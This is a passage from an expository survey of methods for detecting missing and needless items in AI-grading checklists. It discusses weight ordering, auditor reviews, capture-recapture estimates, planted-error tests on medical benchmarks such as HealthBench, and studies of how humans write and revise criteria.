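For the walking tour, suppose the experts settle on three objectives: respecting the limits in the request (0.5), a manageable route (0.3) and enough rest (0.2). Suppose also that each item gets the top rating for one objective and 0 for the others, except that the item on stairs also gets 1 out of 3 for rest, because a flat route is less tiring. With the item weights used earlier (2, 2, 1, 3 and 2), the full checklist weights the objectives in the ratio 5 : 3 : 3 and scores 0.995 for representativeness. Without the rest-break item, the ratio is 5 : 3 : 1 and the score is 0.989. The score drops by only 0.006, but a tour with nowhere to sit for three hours would now get full marks.

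The partial rating hides some of the loss in this example. The researchers deleted items at random, which also keeps the score up because it tends to thin out all the objectives evenly, and the score depends only on their shares. A checklist with one item for each objective can score as well as one with five for each. This probably explains much of why the score dropped by only 0.38 standard deviations. Replacing items with proxies or making them too strict lowered the score by the same amount, so readers can't use the score alone to tell an omission from an over-specification.

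Representativeness also depends to some extent on a reference, because a model writes the list of objectives from the task alone, in less detail than a checklist. If none of the five simulated experts mentions traffic, no objective will cover it, and a checklist that omits the six-lane road can still get a perfect score.

### Weights in the wrong order

A checklist can include a requirement but give it so little weight that failing it barely changes the score, almost as if the requirement had been omitted. To check for this, the Snorkel AI researchers ranked the items in each expert-written checklist by weight and by content validity ratio, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This was possible for 48 of the 60 checklists. In each of the other 12, the panel gave every item the same ratio, so there was no ranking to compare.

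The average correlation was weakly positive, at 0.195. In 10 of the 48 checklists it was negative: items the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight, so an answer may fail the most essential items and still score well. The researchers also calculated how much of the full score an answer would keep if it failed only one item that most of the panel called essential. When that item was the one with the least weight, the answer kept 95 per cent on average. This is mostly due to the length of the checklists, since an answer that fails one of fourteen equally weighted items keeps 93 per cent.

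The ten negative correlations are weaker evidence against the experts than they seem. The deletion experiment implies that the checklists had about 14 items on average, and a rank correlation over so few items has a standard error of nearly 0.3. Even if every writer's weights had the same mildly positive true correlation with the votes, chance would make roughly a quarter of the measured correlations negative, slightly more than the ten of 48 observed. Where the weights and the votes really do conflict, the experts may be right and the simulated panel wrong.

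In another test, the researchers left the items' text unchanged but shifted weight away from the items the panel had called essential and onto the rest. Of the 17 signals, only representativeness changed, because only its formula uses the items' weights. A reviewer who reads the items but ignores their weights would miss this fault.

### Asking people whether anything is missing

A more direct method is to show people the task and the checklist and ask whether the checklist covers what it should. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Claw-Eval* for their benchmark of AI agents, which has 300 tasks with an average of 7.2 checklist items each. They drew 180 tasks whose checklists include items that need a judge's discretion. For each task, two auditors, both senior PhD students in computer science, read the task, the full checklist and the evidence available to the grader. They then judged,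 yes or no, whether the checklist fits the ability the task should measure, whether it adequately covers the key conditions for success, and whether a grader could decide its items from the available evidence. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Type of task | Tasks | Fits the ability | Coverage adequate | Decidable from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office work | 100 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
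| Images, video and documents | 50 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Consultation over several turns | 30 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| All | 180 | 94.4% | 96.1% | 97.2% |

The auditors found the coverage adequate in 173 of 180 cases. They judged each checklist as a whole and only on its key conditions, so a checklist with several smaller omissions could pass. The resulting 96 per cent is therefore not the share of requirements covered, and it isn't comparable with recall, where every unmatched reference item counts against the checklist.

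The procedure also makes omissions hard to notice, because the auditors read the finished checklist before deciding what it ought to contain, and a plausible list of seven items doesn't prompt them to think of an eighth. Some of the consultations concern medication for children, seismic design or labour law, where a computer scientist may not know what an expert would require. Before the audit, a second author had reviewed each checklist for completeness, and Ye and colleagues had revised or removed tasks that failed this review or a trial with several models. A high pass rate is plausible after such filtering, but it is weak evidence about checklists that nobody has reviewed. Ye and colleagues don't report how often the two auditors agreed before their discussions.

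### Estimating how many requirements nobody listed

If the auditors had written their own lists before seeing the checklist, the overlap between the lists would have helped estimate how many items a complete list would contain. Biologists count animals this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992. There, the defects correspond to the fish, and each inspector's findings correspond to one catch.

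Requirements can take the place of the fish too. Suppose two people independently list the requirements of the same task. Anna lists 10, Ben lists 8, and 5 are on both lists:

| | On Ben's list | Not on Ben's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Anna's list | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Not on Anna's list | 3 | unknown | |
| Total | 8 | | |

Ben found 5 of Anna's 10 requirements. If he is equally likely to find those that Anna missed, he found about half of all requirements, and since he listed 8, there should be about 16. The general formula is:

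estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) / number in common = 10 × 8 / 5 = 16

Anna and Ben listed 13 different requirements between them (10 + 8 − 5), so about 3 of the estimated 16 are on neither list. Dividing the number of requirements listed by the estimated total gives an estimate of coverage without a reference checklist: 63 per cent for Anna's list (10/16), 50 per cent for Ben's and 81 per cent for both together. The method can't identify the three missing requirements, but it can help an evaluator decide whether to look for them.

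The formula is unstable for short lists. If the two lists shared 4 requirements instead of 5, the estimated total would be 20; if they shared 6, it would be about 13. If they shared none, the formula would divide by zero. Douglas Chapman's correction, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, avoids dividing by zero and gives 15.5 for Anna and Ben. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared six estimators in simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects and found Chapman's the most suitable for two inspectors. They judged the estimators mainly by whether they led to the right decision about a second inspection, for which a rough estimate is often good enough. For a checklist, the corresponding decision is whether to bring in another writer.

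The more serious problem is bias. The calculation assumes that Ben's chance of finding a requirement doesn't depend on whether Anna found it. Suppose the task really has 24 requirements, and 8 of them, such as toilets, traffic and the August heat, occur to neither writer. Neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 16, because requirements that both writers are bound to forget don't affect the counts.

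The formula gives too low a total when some requirements are more obvious than others, even if the writers never talk to each other and have different training. Suppose there are 10 obvious requirements, which each writer has an 80 per cent chance of finding, and 10 obscure ones, which each has a 20 per cent chance of finding. On average each writer lists 10 requirements and the lists have 6.8 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 15 instead of 20. It puts the number of unlisted requirements at 1.5, when the true average is 6.8. The error is larger when the writers have similar backgrounds, and two copies of one language model may be an extreme case. The estimate can also be too high. If Anna concentrates on health and Ben on history, for example, their lists will have little in common and the formula will give too large a total.

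Experience with software inspections suggests that capture-recapture estimates are usually too low. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared estimates from real inspections of requirements documents with the actual number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the models was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimation to assumptions that don't quite hold in software development, and they improved their estimates with a correction based on past experience.

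With checklists, the number of items in common would also depend on what counts as the same requirement. A strict matching rule leaves fewer matches and therefore raises the estimated total. Needless items raise it too. If two of the items that only Anna listed are over-specifications like the museum, she found only 8 requirements, and the estimate drops from 16 to 12.8. Someone would have to remove such items before counting.

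No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to evaluation checklists. The nearest use in AI research is in *Apodex Discovery* (2026), where an AI agent has to use the method to estimate the number of distinct documents in several overlapping collections. But some checklist projects already produce the data needed to try the method on checklists. RubricBench's checklists, for example, keep only the items that appear on both of two annotators' separate lists. If those two lists looked like Anna's and Ben's, the final checklist would contain 5 of an estimated 16 requirements.

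## Exposing missing questions by planting errors in answers

Evaluators can also test a checklist by inserting one known error into an answer, instead of damaging the checklist as the Snorkel AI researchers did. The same judge then grades the original and altered answers with the same checklist. If the score falls, at least one item detected the error. If the scores tie, no item detected it, except in the rare case where two changed verdicts cancel out.

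In mutation testing, software engineers put bugs into a program on purpose and count how many its tests catch. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to checklists written by models. In one example, a user asked for a tahini recipe and the original answer scored 100 out of 100. A model then changed one sentence to claim falsely that toasting sesame seeds fully removes their oils, and the altered recipe also scored 100. The checklist's seven items covered things like ingredients and preparation steps, but not whether the cooking advice was true. After a revision added an item for this and reworded two others, the original still scored 100, but the altered recipe scored 87.5.

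Hasanbeig and colleagues draw the same parallel for their spreadsheet checklists, using the rates of wrongly passed and wrongly failed attempts in place of the share of bugs caught. Earlier work planted errors to test judges that had no checklist. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro with a plain grading prompt failed to mark down 321 (61 per cent) of 528 long answers that contained a planted error.

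### Counting wins, ties and losses

A pair counts as a win if the original scores higher than the altered version, and as a loss if the altered version scores higher. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, an Oxford study of medical checklists, combine the outcomes in one number:

paired AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. The paired version compares each original answer only with its own copy that has planted errors. It is 1 if the original always scores higher and 0.5 if the original scores higher as often as it scores lower, including when every pair ties.

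As an example, we plant five errors, one at a time, in Plan B, the good walking tour with two café stops, and score the results with the complete five-item checklist.

| Planted error | Original | Altered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tour lasts four hours | 1.00 | 0.80 | Win |
| The route climbs a long staircase | 1.00 | 0.70 | Win |
| The café stops are gone | 1.00 | 0.80 | Win |
| The route crosses a six-lane road | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
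| One of the cafés closed last year | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |

The paired AUROC is (3 + ½ × 2)/5 = 0.80. If we delete the item on rest breaks, the third pair also becomes a tie and the AUROC drops to (2 + ½ × 3)/5 = 0.70. So planting errors can expose a deleted item, but only if someone plants the matching error.

Four wins and one loss would also give 0.80, so the share of ties needs to be reported separately. Losses can happen when the judge's verdict on an unrelated item changes, or when the error earns credit. For example, needless advice to call an ambulance might satisfy an item about safety warnings.

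### Does a more specific checklist help?

The first study by Farrow and colleagues uses 490 pairs of answers from MedHallu, a collection of medical questions that each have one correct answer and one hallucinated (convincing but false) answer. MedHallu rates each false answer as easy, medium or hard according to how many of three strong models failed to detect it. The researchers left out another 510 pairs because the correct answer made sense only to someone who had read the source, which revealed that it was the correct one.

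They compared three kinds of checklist. The first was a generic 12-item list that they wrote themselves and used for every question. It included items on accuracy, relevance and completeness. The second came from OpenRubrics, a model that writes a list for each question but is designed to state universal principles. The third came from RubricHub, a procedure that produces long lists of particular facts. Three judges of increasing ability graded all the answers. The table gives the paired AUROC for all 490 pairs, with the figure for the 195 hard pairs in brackets.

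| Checklist | Average number of items | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12 | 0.583 (0.397) | 0.649 (0.500) | 0.794 (0.641) |
| OpenRubrics | 8.4 | 0.626 (0.513) | 0.658 (0.582) | 0.669 (0.580) |
| RubricHub | 28.8 | 0.785 (0.736) | 0.817 (0.767) | 0.826 (0.792) |

With the generic list, the result depends heavily on the judge's existing knowledge. Qwen3-14B preferred the false answer in 46.7 per cent of the hard pairs and the correct one in only 26.2 per cent. With RubricHub's lists, the three judges perform similarly because the items specify which facts to look for. Farrow and colleagues conclude that more specific checklists separate true from false answers better. That holds for RubricHub, but GPT-4.1 did better with the generic list than with OpenRubrics, so writing a new list for every question isn't enough by itself.

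To find out which items help tell the paired answers apart, the researchers had a model pick out those that could be checked against a reference book, such as an item on the cause of type 1 diabetes. These items made up 79 per cent of RubricHub's items for the hard questions. Without them, GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6 to 39 per cent.

Part of that drop may be due to list length, because removing the fact-checking items cut the average list from 29 items to 6, and shorter lists tie more often whatever they contain. The study doesn't compare this with removing the same number of items at random. Of the fact-checking items, 18.5 per cent favoured the correct answer, only slightly more than the 15.0 per cent of other items that did. The difference is large only among items that at least one of the two answers met, at 69 against 32 per cent.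 Of the fact-checking items, 73 per cent were met by neither answer, so many required details that even the correct answer lacked. In a checklist with a pass mark, those items would be over-specifications.

RubricHub also had an unusual advantage. MedHallu's correct answers are the conclusions of research abstracts, and the researchers gave RubricHub the rest of each abstract. A much simpler model that only checked whether the abstract supported an answer separated the hard pairs about as well, so the bottom row of the table is probably close to a best case.

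### Thirteen kinds of clinical error

A false answer in MedHallu differs from the correct one in wording and detail as well as in truth. For their second study, Farrow and colleagues planted single errors in answers that otherwise stayed the same:

1. OpenAI's o3 answers a question from a medical benchmark.
2. Two models independently decide which of 13 types of error the answer could contain. A dosage error, for instance, needs an answer that gives a dose.
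3. Another model, which doesn't see the checklist, inserts the error with a small edit. For a dosage error it may replace at most six tokens (words or parts of words).
4. A program checks the size of the edit. A model then checks that the error is present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and reads naturally. A failed edit gets one more attempt.
5. The benchmark's usual judge grades both versions with the benchmark's own checklist.

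They did this for HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Physicians wrote the checklists for HealthBench and for HealthBench Professional, which consists of questions that clinicians ask in their work. A model generated LiveMedBench's checklists from reference answers to clinical cases posted online.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original higher | Tie | Altered higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
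| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

If we count ties and losses as missed errors, the checklists missed 69 per cent of errors on HealthBench, 84 per cent on LiveMedBench and 93 per cent on HealthBench Professional. A model trained with the score as its reward is also not penalised for such errors.

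To check whether the planted errors were trivial, twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. They saw the edit highlighted and judged whether it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said it could in 80.3 per cent of the 234 reviews. In one pair, the edit replaced paracetamol or ibuprofen with aspirin in advice about a child's ear infection. Both reviewers objected, and one cited Reye's syndrome, a dangerous reaction to aspirin in children.

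The two reviewers of a pair agreed in 69.2 per cent of cases. Most of the disagreement concerned errors that add false confidence to sound advice. In one answer about hair transplants, for instance, the planted error was an invented study supporting a figure that was already correct. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's treatment, but a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent. "Could it change" is also a lenient question, so some of the errors judged harmful may have been harmless. Even if a fifth of the planted errors were harmless and the HealthBench checklists missed all of them, the checklists would still have missed about 61 per cent of the harmful ones.

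The next table gives the share of errors missed for each error type. A dash marks fewer than 30 pairs. The last column comes from a separate analysis, in which three models decided by majority vote whether any of the physician-written items for a HealthBench question concerned the altered content.

| Planted error | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional | No relevant item (HealthBench) |
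|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (playing down an urgent problem) | 27.2% | 64.1% | 89.8% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 39.5% | 62.0% | 85.8% | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 43.3% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 47% |
| Over-triage (needless urgency) | 53.4% | 75.8% | 92.7% | 47% |
| Omitted step or warning | 66.4% | 83.1% | 90.4% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 68.7% | 76.2% | 87.9% | 41% |
| Overgeneralised finding | 79.7% | 90.9% | 94.1% | 64% |
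| Wrong dosage | 80.1% | 91.1% | 96.4% | 72% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 81.0% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 80% |
| Invented evidence | 81.2% | 91.5% | 95.4% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | 82.2% | 90.7% | 97.9% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold or target value | 84.2% | 88.5% | 94.2% | 88% |
| Failure to ask for information | – | 79.6% | – | – |

Medical importance doesn't explain the order. The HealthBench checklists missed at least four fifths of both the wrong dosages and the wrong thresholds, even though every reviewer who saw one of these errors judged that it could change the patient's care. Those judgments cover only nine pairs of each type.

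### Errors that the writer anticipated

A checklist writer is likely to anticipate the errors near the top of the table. A physician writing items for a question about chest pain knows that some answers will play down the symptoms, so an item on emergency care is an obvious choice. But the physician has no reason to write an item about a study that one answer will invent, or about the dose of a drug that the question never mentions.

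In the HealthBench columns, the checklists tended to miss errors for which they had no relevant item. Across all error types, 66 per cent of the altered answers had no relevant item, and Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limit on what the checklists can detect.

Their data support this only in part, because checklists often missed the error even when they had a relevant item. Individual relevant items had a paired AUROC of 0.609, so they favoured the original only 22 percentage points more often than the altered version. Unrelated items were close to chance, at 0.508. The problem is clearest for omitted steps, where only 35 per cent of answers had no relevant item but the checklists missed 66 per cent of the errors. One possible reason is that an answer can still get a yes on an item about follow-up care, for example, after losing one of several follow-up instructions.

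Instead of anticipating each error, a checklist can use broad items, such as the 34 that HealthBench reuses across questions. These detected wrong treatments about as well as relevant question-specific items did (0.667 against 0.677). On wrong thresholds they were no better than chance, at 0.501, while relevant specific items reached 0.638. The result for wrong dosages was similar. Apparently, a judge with a broad item can recognise a bad treatment but misses a wrong number unless an item directs it there.

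Adding items alone does little to expose planted errors. Paired AUROC was 0.573 for HealthBench questions with 2 to 6 items, 0.638 for those with 10 to 13, and 0.597 for those with more than 16. Longer lists produced fewer ties, but the share of untied pairs in which the original answer scored higher fell from 88 per cent for the shortest lists to 68 per cent for the longest. Each extra item gives the judge another chance to change a verdict for no good reason, so many of the broken ties are noise.

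List length also complicates any comparison between physicians and models as checklist writers. LiveMedBench's model-generated lists missed more errors than the physicians' lists in HealthBench, which average 11.5 items, but fewer than the physicians' lists in HealthBench Professional, which average only 2.2. For lists of 2 to 6 items, the figure was 0.573 on HealthBench and ranged from 0.530 to 0.559 on LiveMedBench. That difference is within the margin of error, and the questions also differ, so the data don't show that either kind of writer leaves fewer gaps. Error types rank similarly on HealthBench and LiveMedBench (a rank correlation of 0.687, where 1 would be identical), which shows that both leave gaps in similar places.

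### What targeted items and fact checks recover

Even when a judge is told about errors that checklist writers may not have anticipated, it can still miss most errors of some types. Farrow and colleagues turned the definitions of 13 error types into checklist items, each with a 7-point penalty, and had GPT-4.1 apply all 13 to the original and altered HealthBench answers. Using the matching item, GPT-4.1 flagged 90.6 per cent of the invented evidence, 86.4 per cent of the over-triage and 61.8 per cent of the wrong treatments. It flagged only 2.2 per cent of the omissions, and only 30.8 per cent of the wrong dosages and 16.7 per cent of the wrong thresholds, for which the items didn't supply the correct numbers.

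Twelve of the 13 items flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the 500 original answers. The other, on failing to ask for information, flagged about 45 per cent, which made it useless as a test. The low figures for the rest can mislead, however. When the researchers replaced invented studies with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still called 29 of 30 fabricated, in some cases because it thought the publication date was in the future. It also rejected 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. The item on invented studies seems to penalise cited studies in general, and it probably flagged few of the original answers because they rarely cited any.

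A second trial used web searches to avoid relying on a judge's memory. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims (32 on average), searched the web for each one and decided whether the results supported it. The trial covered 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied under the ordinary checklist. The procedure picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7 per cent of the pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5 per cent of those cases. Overall, it caught about 78 per cent of the planted errors, including every invented study.

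But the same check also flagged the original text in 55.3 per cent of pairs. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these flags may point to real mistakes by o3. The trial shows that web searches can find errors that a checklist misses, but it can't show that they grade answers fairly until someone separates the real mistakes from the false alarms. Farrow and colleagues treat it as a prototype.

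### What a tie leaves open

A tie can also come from the judge or from an item's wording. In another example from Yang and colleagues, an answer estimates how many words people speak each day, and the planted error gives 130 × 60 as 78,000 instead of 7,800. The checklist already had an item that ruled out major calculation errors, but the judge gave the altered answer full marks on that item, and did so again in three repeat gradings. The answer lost points only after the item was reworded to cover intermediate calculations too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) documents similar lapses, including a judge that passed an entry lacking the study title that the item explicitly required.

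Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with two other judges to see how much the judge matters. GPT-4.1 had scored the original answer higher in 30.8 per cent of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 39.8 per cent and GLM 5.2 in 40.9 per cent, though GLM 5.2 also preferred the altered answer more often. For unsupported extra diagnoses, the paired AUROC was 0.512 with GPT-4.1 and 0.780 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the misses in the table by error type are therefore due to GPT-4.1's grading. But every judge missed about 60 per cent or more of the errors, so a better judge alone would probably not close the gap.

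Graders vary outside medicine too. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven errors in copies of one project, and only invented data lowered the mark substantially. Removing a latitude adjustment that the write-up still described lowered the average mark from 95 to 90. One grader took off 15 points for this, while another gave both the original and the altered version 100.

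Planted errors are also artificial. Each is a small edit to a fluent answer, whereas a model that gets a diagnosis wrong by itself may base the rest of its answer on that mistake, giving more checklist items a chance to detect it. The share of planted errors missed also depends on which model wrote the answers. With the same model planting the errors, HealthBench checklists detected 46.7 per cent of those in answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a weaker medical model, and 30.8 per cent of those in o3's answers. The greater length of o3's answers explains only part of the difference.

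A checklist may also be meant to test only part of an answer. A physician who writes two items for a question in HealthBench Professional may want to know only whether the answer gets the main point right. Those items can still serve their purpose if they miss a wrong dose for a secondary drug, but a high score on them is not evidence that the whole answer is safe.

Finally, evaluators can plant only the errors they think of, so the method won't reveal that a checklist lacks an item for a failure nobody has noticed. The 13 error types come from published reports of how medical models fail and from the comments of a clinical panel. The method also doesn't expose needless items. If a checklist needlessly requires a visit to the museum, Plan B fails that item with or without the planted error, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal the problem.

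## What human writers omit and over-specify

Physicians wrote the HealthBench checklists that missed most of the planted errors, but that test can't show whether such gaps are typical of human writers. Answering that requires checking human-written and model-written checklists for the same faults, as the Snorkel AI researchers did in the first version of *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (April 2026).

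### Human-written and synthetic checklists compared

Three experts annotated 85 checklists from five sources for eight types of fault. People wrote the checklists from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complicated instructions, and from ResearchRubrics. Models wrote the checklists from WildChecklists, OpenRubrics and AutoRubrics, which the researchers call synthetic.

The first version gives percentages but not the number of checklists in each group. All the percentages in the table below fit 19 human-written and 30 synthetic checklists. They also fit 38 human-written or 60 synthetic ones, but no combination adds up to the full 85 checklists, so the comparison must leave some out. The table uses the smallest groups that fit. Its last column gives the probability, from Fisher's exact test, of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed if both kinds of checklist had the fault equally often.

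| Fault | Human-written | Synthetic | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing item | 47.4% (9 of 19) | 36.7% (11 of 30) | 0.56 |
| Misaligned or rigid item | 63.2% (12 of 19) | 20.0% (6 of 30) | 0.005 |
| Subjective wording | 52.6% (10 of 19) | 86.7% (26 of 30) | 0.02 |

The difference in missing items could easily be due to chance. With groups this small, the true rate for human-written checklists could plausibly be anywhere from 18 percentage points below the rate for synthetic ones to 39 points above it. So the comparison doesn't show that people omit more than models, or that they omit equally often. The difference in misaligned or rigid items is very unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the fact that the researchers compared eight types of fault, which made a large difference in one of them more likely by luck. The difference in subjective wording is less certain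 after the same allowance. The larger groups that fit within 85 lead to the same conclusions about missing and rigid items.

A difference that isn't due to chance may still have little to do with who wrote the checklists. The two groups come from different projects with different tasks, and their checklists probably differ in length. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 26 items per checklist, while checklists from OpenRubrics averaged about 8 in the medical tests by Farrow and colleagues. A checklist counts as rigid if it contains even one rigid item. If every item had a 4 per cent chance of being rigid, whoever wrote it, 65 per cent of 26-item checklists would count as rigid, compared with 28 per cent of 8-item checklists. Length alone could therefore produce much of the gap.

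The middle row also combines two faults. A checklist is misaligned if it grades the wrong objective or assumes a context that the task doesn't mention, and rigid if its items are over-constrained. The researchers give the example of a checklist that requires a haiku about winter to include at least five academic citations. Both faults can make a good answer fail, but the percentages don't show how common each one is. They also don't measure coverage, because a checklist that omits one requirement counts the same as one that omits ten.

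The revised version drops the comparison and uses the 85 checklists only to explain how the researchers developed their types of fault. Experts reviewed the checklists in four rounds and refined the definitions after each round. In the first round they had no list of faults, so they wrote criticisms in their own words. This may be why the percentages cover fewer than 85 checklists, though the researchers don't say so. The numbers in the table give some reason to suspect that human-written checklists are often too rigid, but they aren't evidence either way on omissions.

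### How physicians wrote the HealthBench items

HealthBench is the largest body of expert-written items discussed so far. Its physicians wrote items for particular conversations and gave them weights from −10 to 10. OpenAI adopted the 34 consensus items, which are broad and recur across conversations, based on agreement among physicians. One covers emergency referrals. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations have at least one consensus item that earns points.

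However, a HealthBench score mostly measures performance on the question-specific items. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the checklists for 3,474 of the HealthBench conversations to test Google's AI Overviews. These checklists contained 35,028 question-specific items and 6,152 consensus items, or about ten and two per conversation. About 30 per cent of all the items describe content that an answer should avoid. To write such an item, a physician has to think of a mistake that an answer might contain.

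Consensus items and question-specific items probably have different weaknesses. The consensus items did little to catch the planted wrong doses, but agreement among physicians should keep one doctor's preferences out of them. A question-specific item can be more exact, but it may also reflect a habit of the physician who wrote it. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not explaining transparently why its writers prioritised one point over another. It instead has a model derive items from clinical guidelines, so that each item has a source. A stated reason would help a reviewer decide whether an unusual requirement reflects medical knowledge or personal taste.

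The number of items is also up to the writer. The checklists in *Does the Citation Matter?* have between 2 and 48 items, while *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has exactly 30 for every case. A fixed number makes scores easier to compare, but a simple case may not have 30 requirements. A writer who runs out might fill the remaining places with items that are merely nice to have, though this is conjecture. The benchmark's scoring rule limits the harm, because an answer has to meet only 10 of the 30 items to earn any credit.

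### How far physicians agree with one another

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made about answers in HealthBench. Each judgement is a yes or no on whether one answer meets one consensus item. The judgements covered 29,511 pairs of answer and item, usually with two physicians per pair, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the pairs.

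The agreement rate of 77.5 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because the physicians said yes in 77.0 per cent of all judgements. Two people who said yes at random that often would agree about 65 per cent of the time. HealthBench reports a lower range, 55 to 75 per cent, both for agreement between physicians and for agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1. The figures probably differ because HealthBench's range comes from macro F1, which gives yes and no verdicts equal weight although no is much rarer.

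Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict doctors did not cause the disagreement. Differences between items accounted for 15.8 per cent of the variation, and the remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case. Borgohain and Mariathas could explain very little of this remainder with the medical specialty, the wording of the items or the other features they examined.

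One thing that did make a difference was whether the conversation left out information. For each conversation in one part of the data, physicians had recorded whether there was uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could resolve | 28.0% |

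Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously as when the question was clear. They disagreed no more often about questions that medicine can't settle than about clear ones. But this distinction explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

These figures don't measure how far physicians agree on what belongs in a checklist. The graders received items that OpenAI had already adopted, and couldn't mark an item as needless or add a missing one. They also graded only the 34 consensus items, but question-specific items make up 85 per cent of the sample in *Does the Citation Matter?*. Physicians would probably agree less on which items to write than on whether an answer meets a given item, because the choice is much wider. For example, when a user leaves out a patient's age, one writer may assume an adult and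 another may want the answer to include a question about it. HealthBench's published judgements can't be used to test this prediction.

### What people notice only while grading

A writer who sees only the task has to imagine how answers will fail. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed what happens when people then see real answers. They built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests yes-or-no criteria for a task. The user edits the criteria, adds others and marks a sample of answers as good or bad. EvalGen then looks for automatic checks that agree with those marks. Nine people who use language models in their work tried it, nearly all on extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

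Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria as they graded more answers. Shankar and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" for this. The participants needed criteria to grade answers, but had to start grading to find out what those criteria were. One participant wondered whether an answer could list "Nike" when the tweet mentioned it only in the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

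Two participants graded some answers before choosing any criteria, and one of them discovered rules that weren't in the prompt by doing so. Some of those who chose their criteria first regretted it, and one recommended that the tool make everyone look at 20 examples beforehand.

If drift is common, people who write a checklist before seeing any answers will tend to leave out items for kinds of failure they have never met. This fits the planted-error results, where the physicians' lists seldom had an item relevant to an invented study or a wrong threshold. Knowing to expect this type of gap doesn't tell the writer which items to add.

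Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine all criteria before judging answers, but their study shows only that these participants hadn't done so in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. Most had started from GPT-4's suggestions, so some of the criteria they added may have filled gaps in the model's list that they wouldn't have left in their own. A specialist who has graded hundreds of similar answers might need far fewer revisions, because those answers can reveal criteria just as new ones do.

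### Items that fit the answers too closely

Seeing answers can also lead people to change a checklist for the wrong reasons. Two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they rejected any answer that contained something else. After seeing that the answers varied in this respect, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

The participants may have realised from the answers that an occasional common noun does no harm, in which case the change corrected an over-specified criterion. Or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could manage, and turned a sound item into one that lets faulty answers pass. The record of the session looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the participants needed the entities for. If they were building an index of companies, for instance, each common noun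 would be an error.

Reading answers may also lead writers to drop concerns they started with. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, some themes became less common in the criteria of both domain experts and lay users once they began reviewing outputs. One explanation the study offers is that concrete outputs narrowed participants' focus. For example, someone who reviews ten walking tours on flat ground may drop the item on stairs because it seems irrelevant, even though the eleventh tour may include climbing a bell tower.

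One way to test whether a revised item is a real requirement is to apply it to new answers, preferably from a different model, and have someone who hasn't seen the checklist give each answer an overall grade. A real requirement should still tend to separate good answers from bad ones. If the item only describes quirks of the first batch, nearly all the new answers will probably pass it, or good and bad ones will fail it alike.

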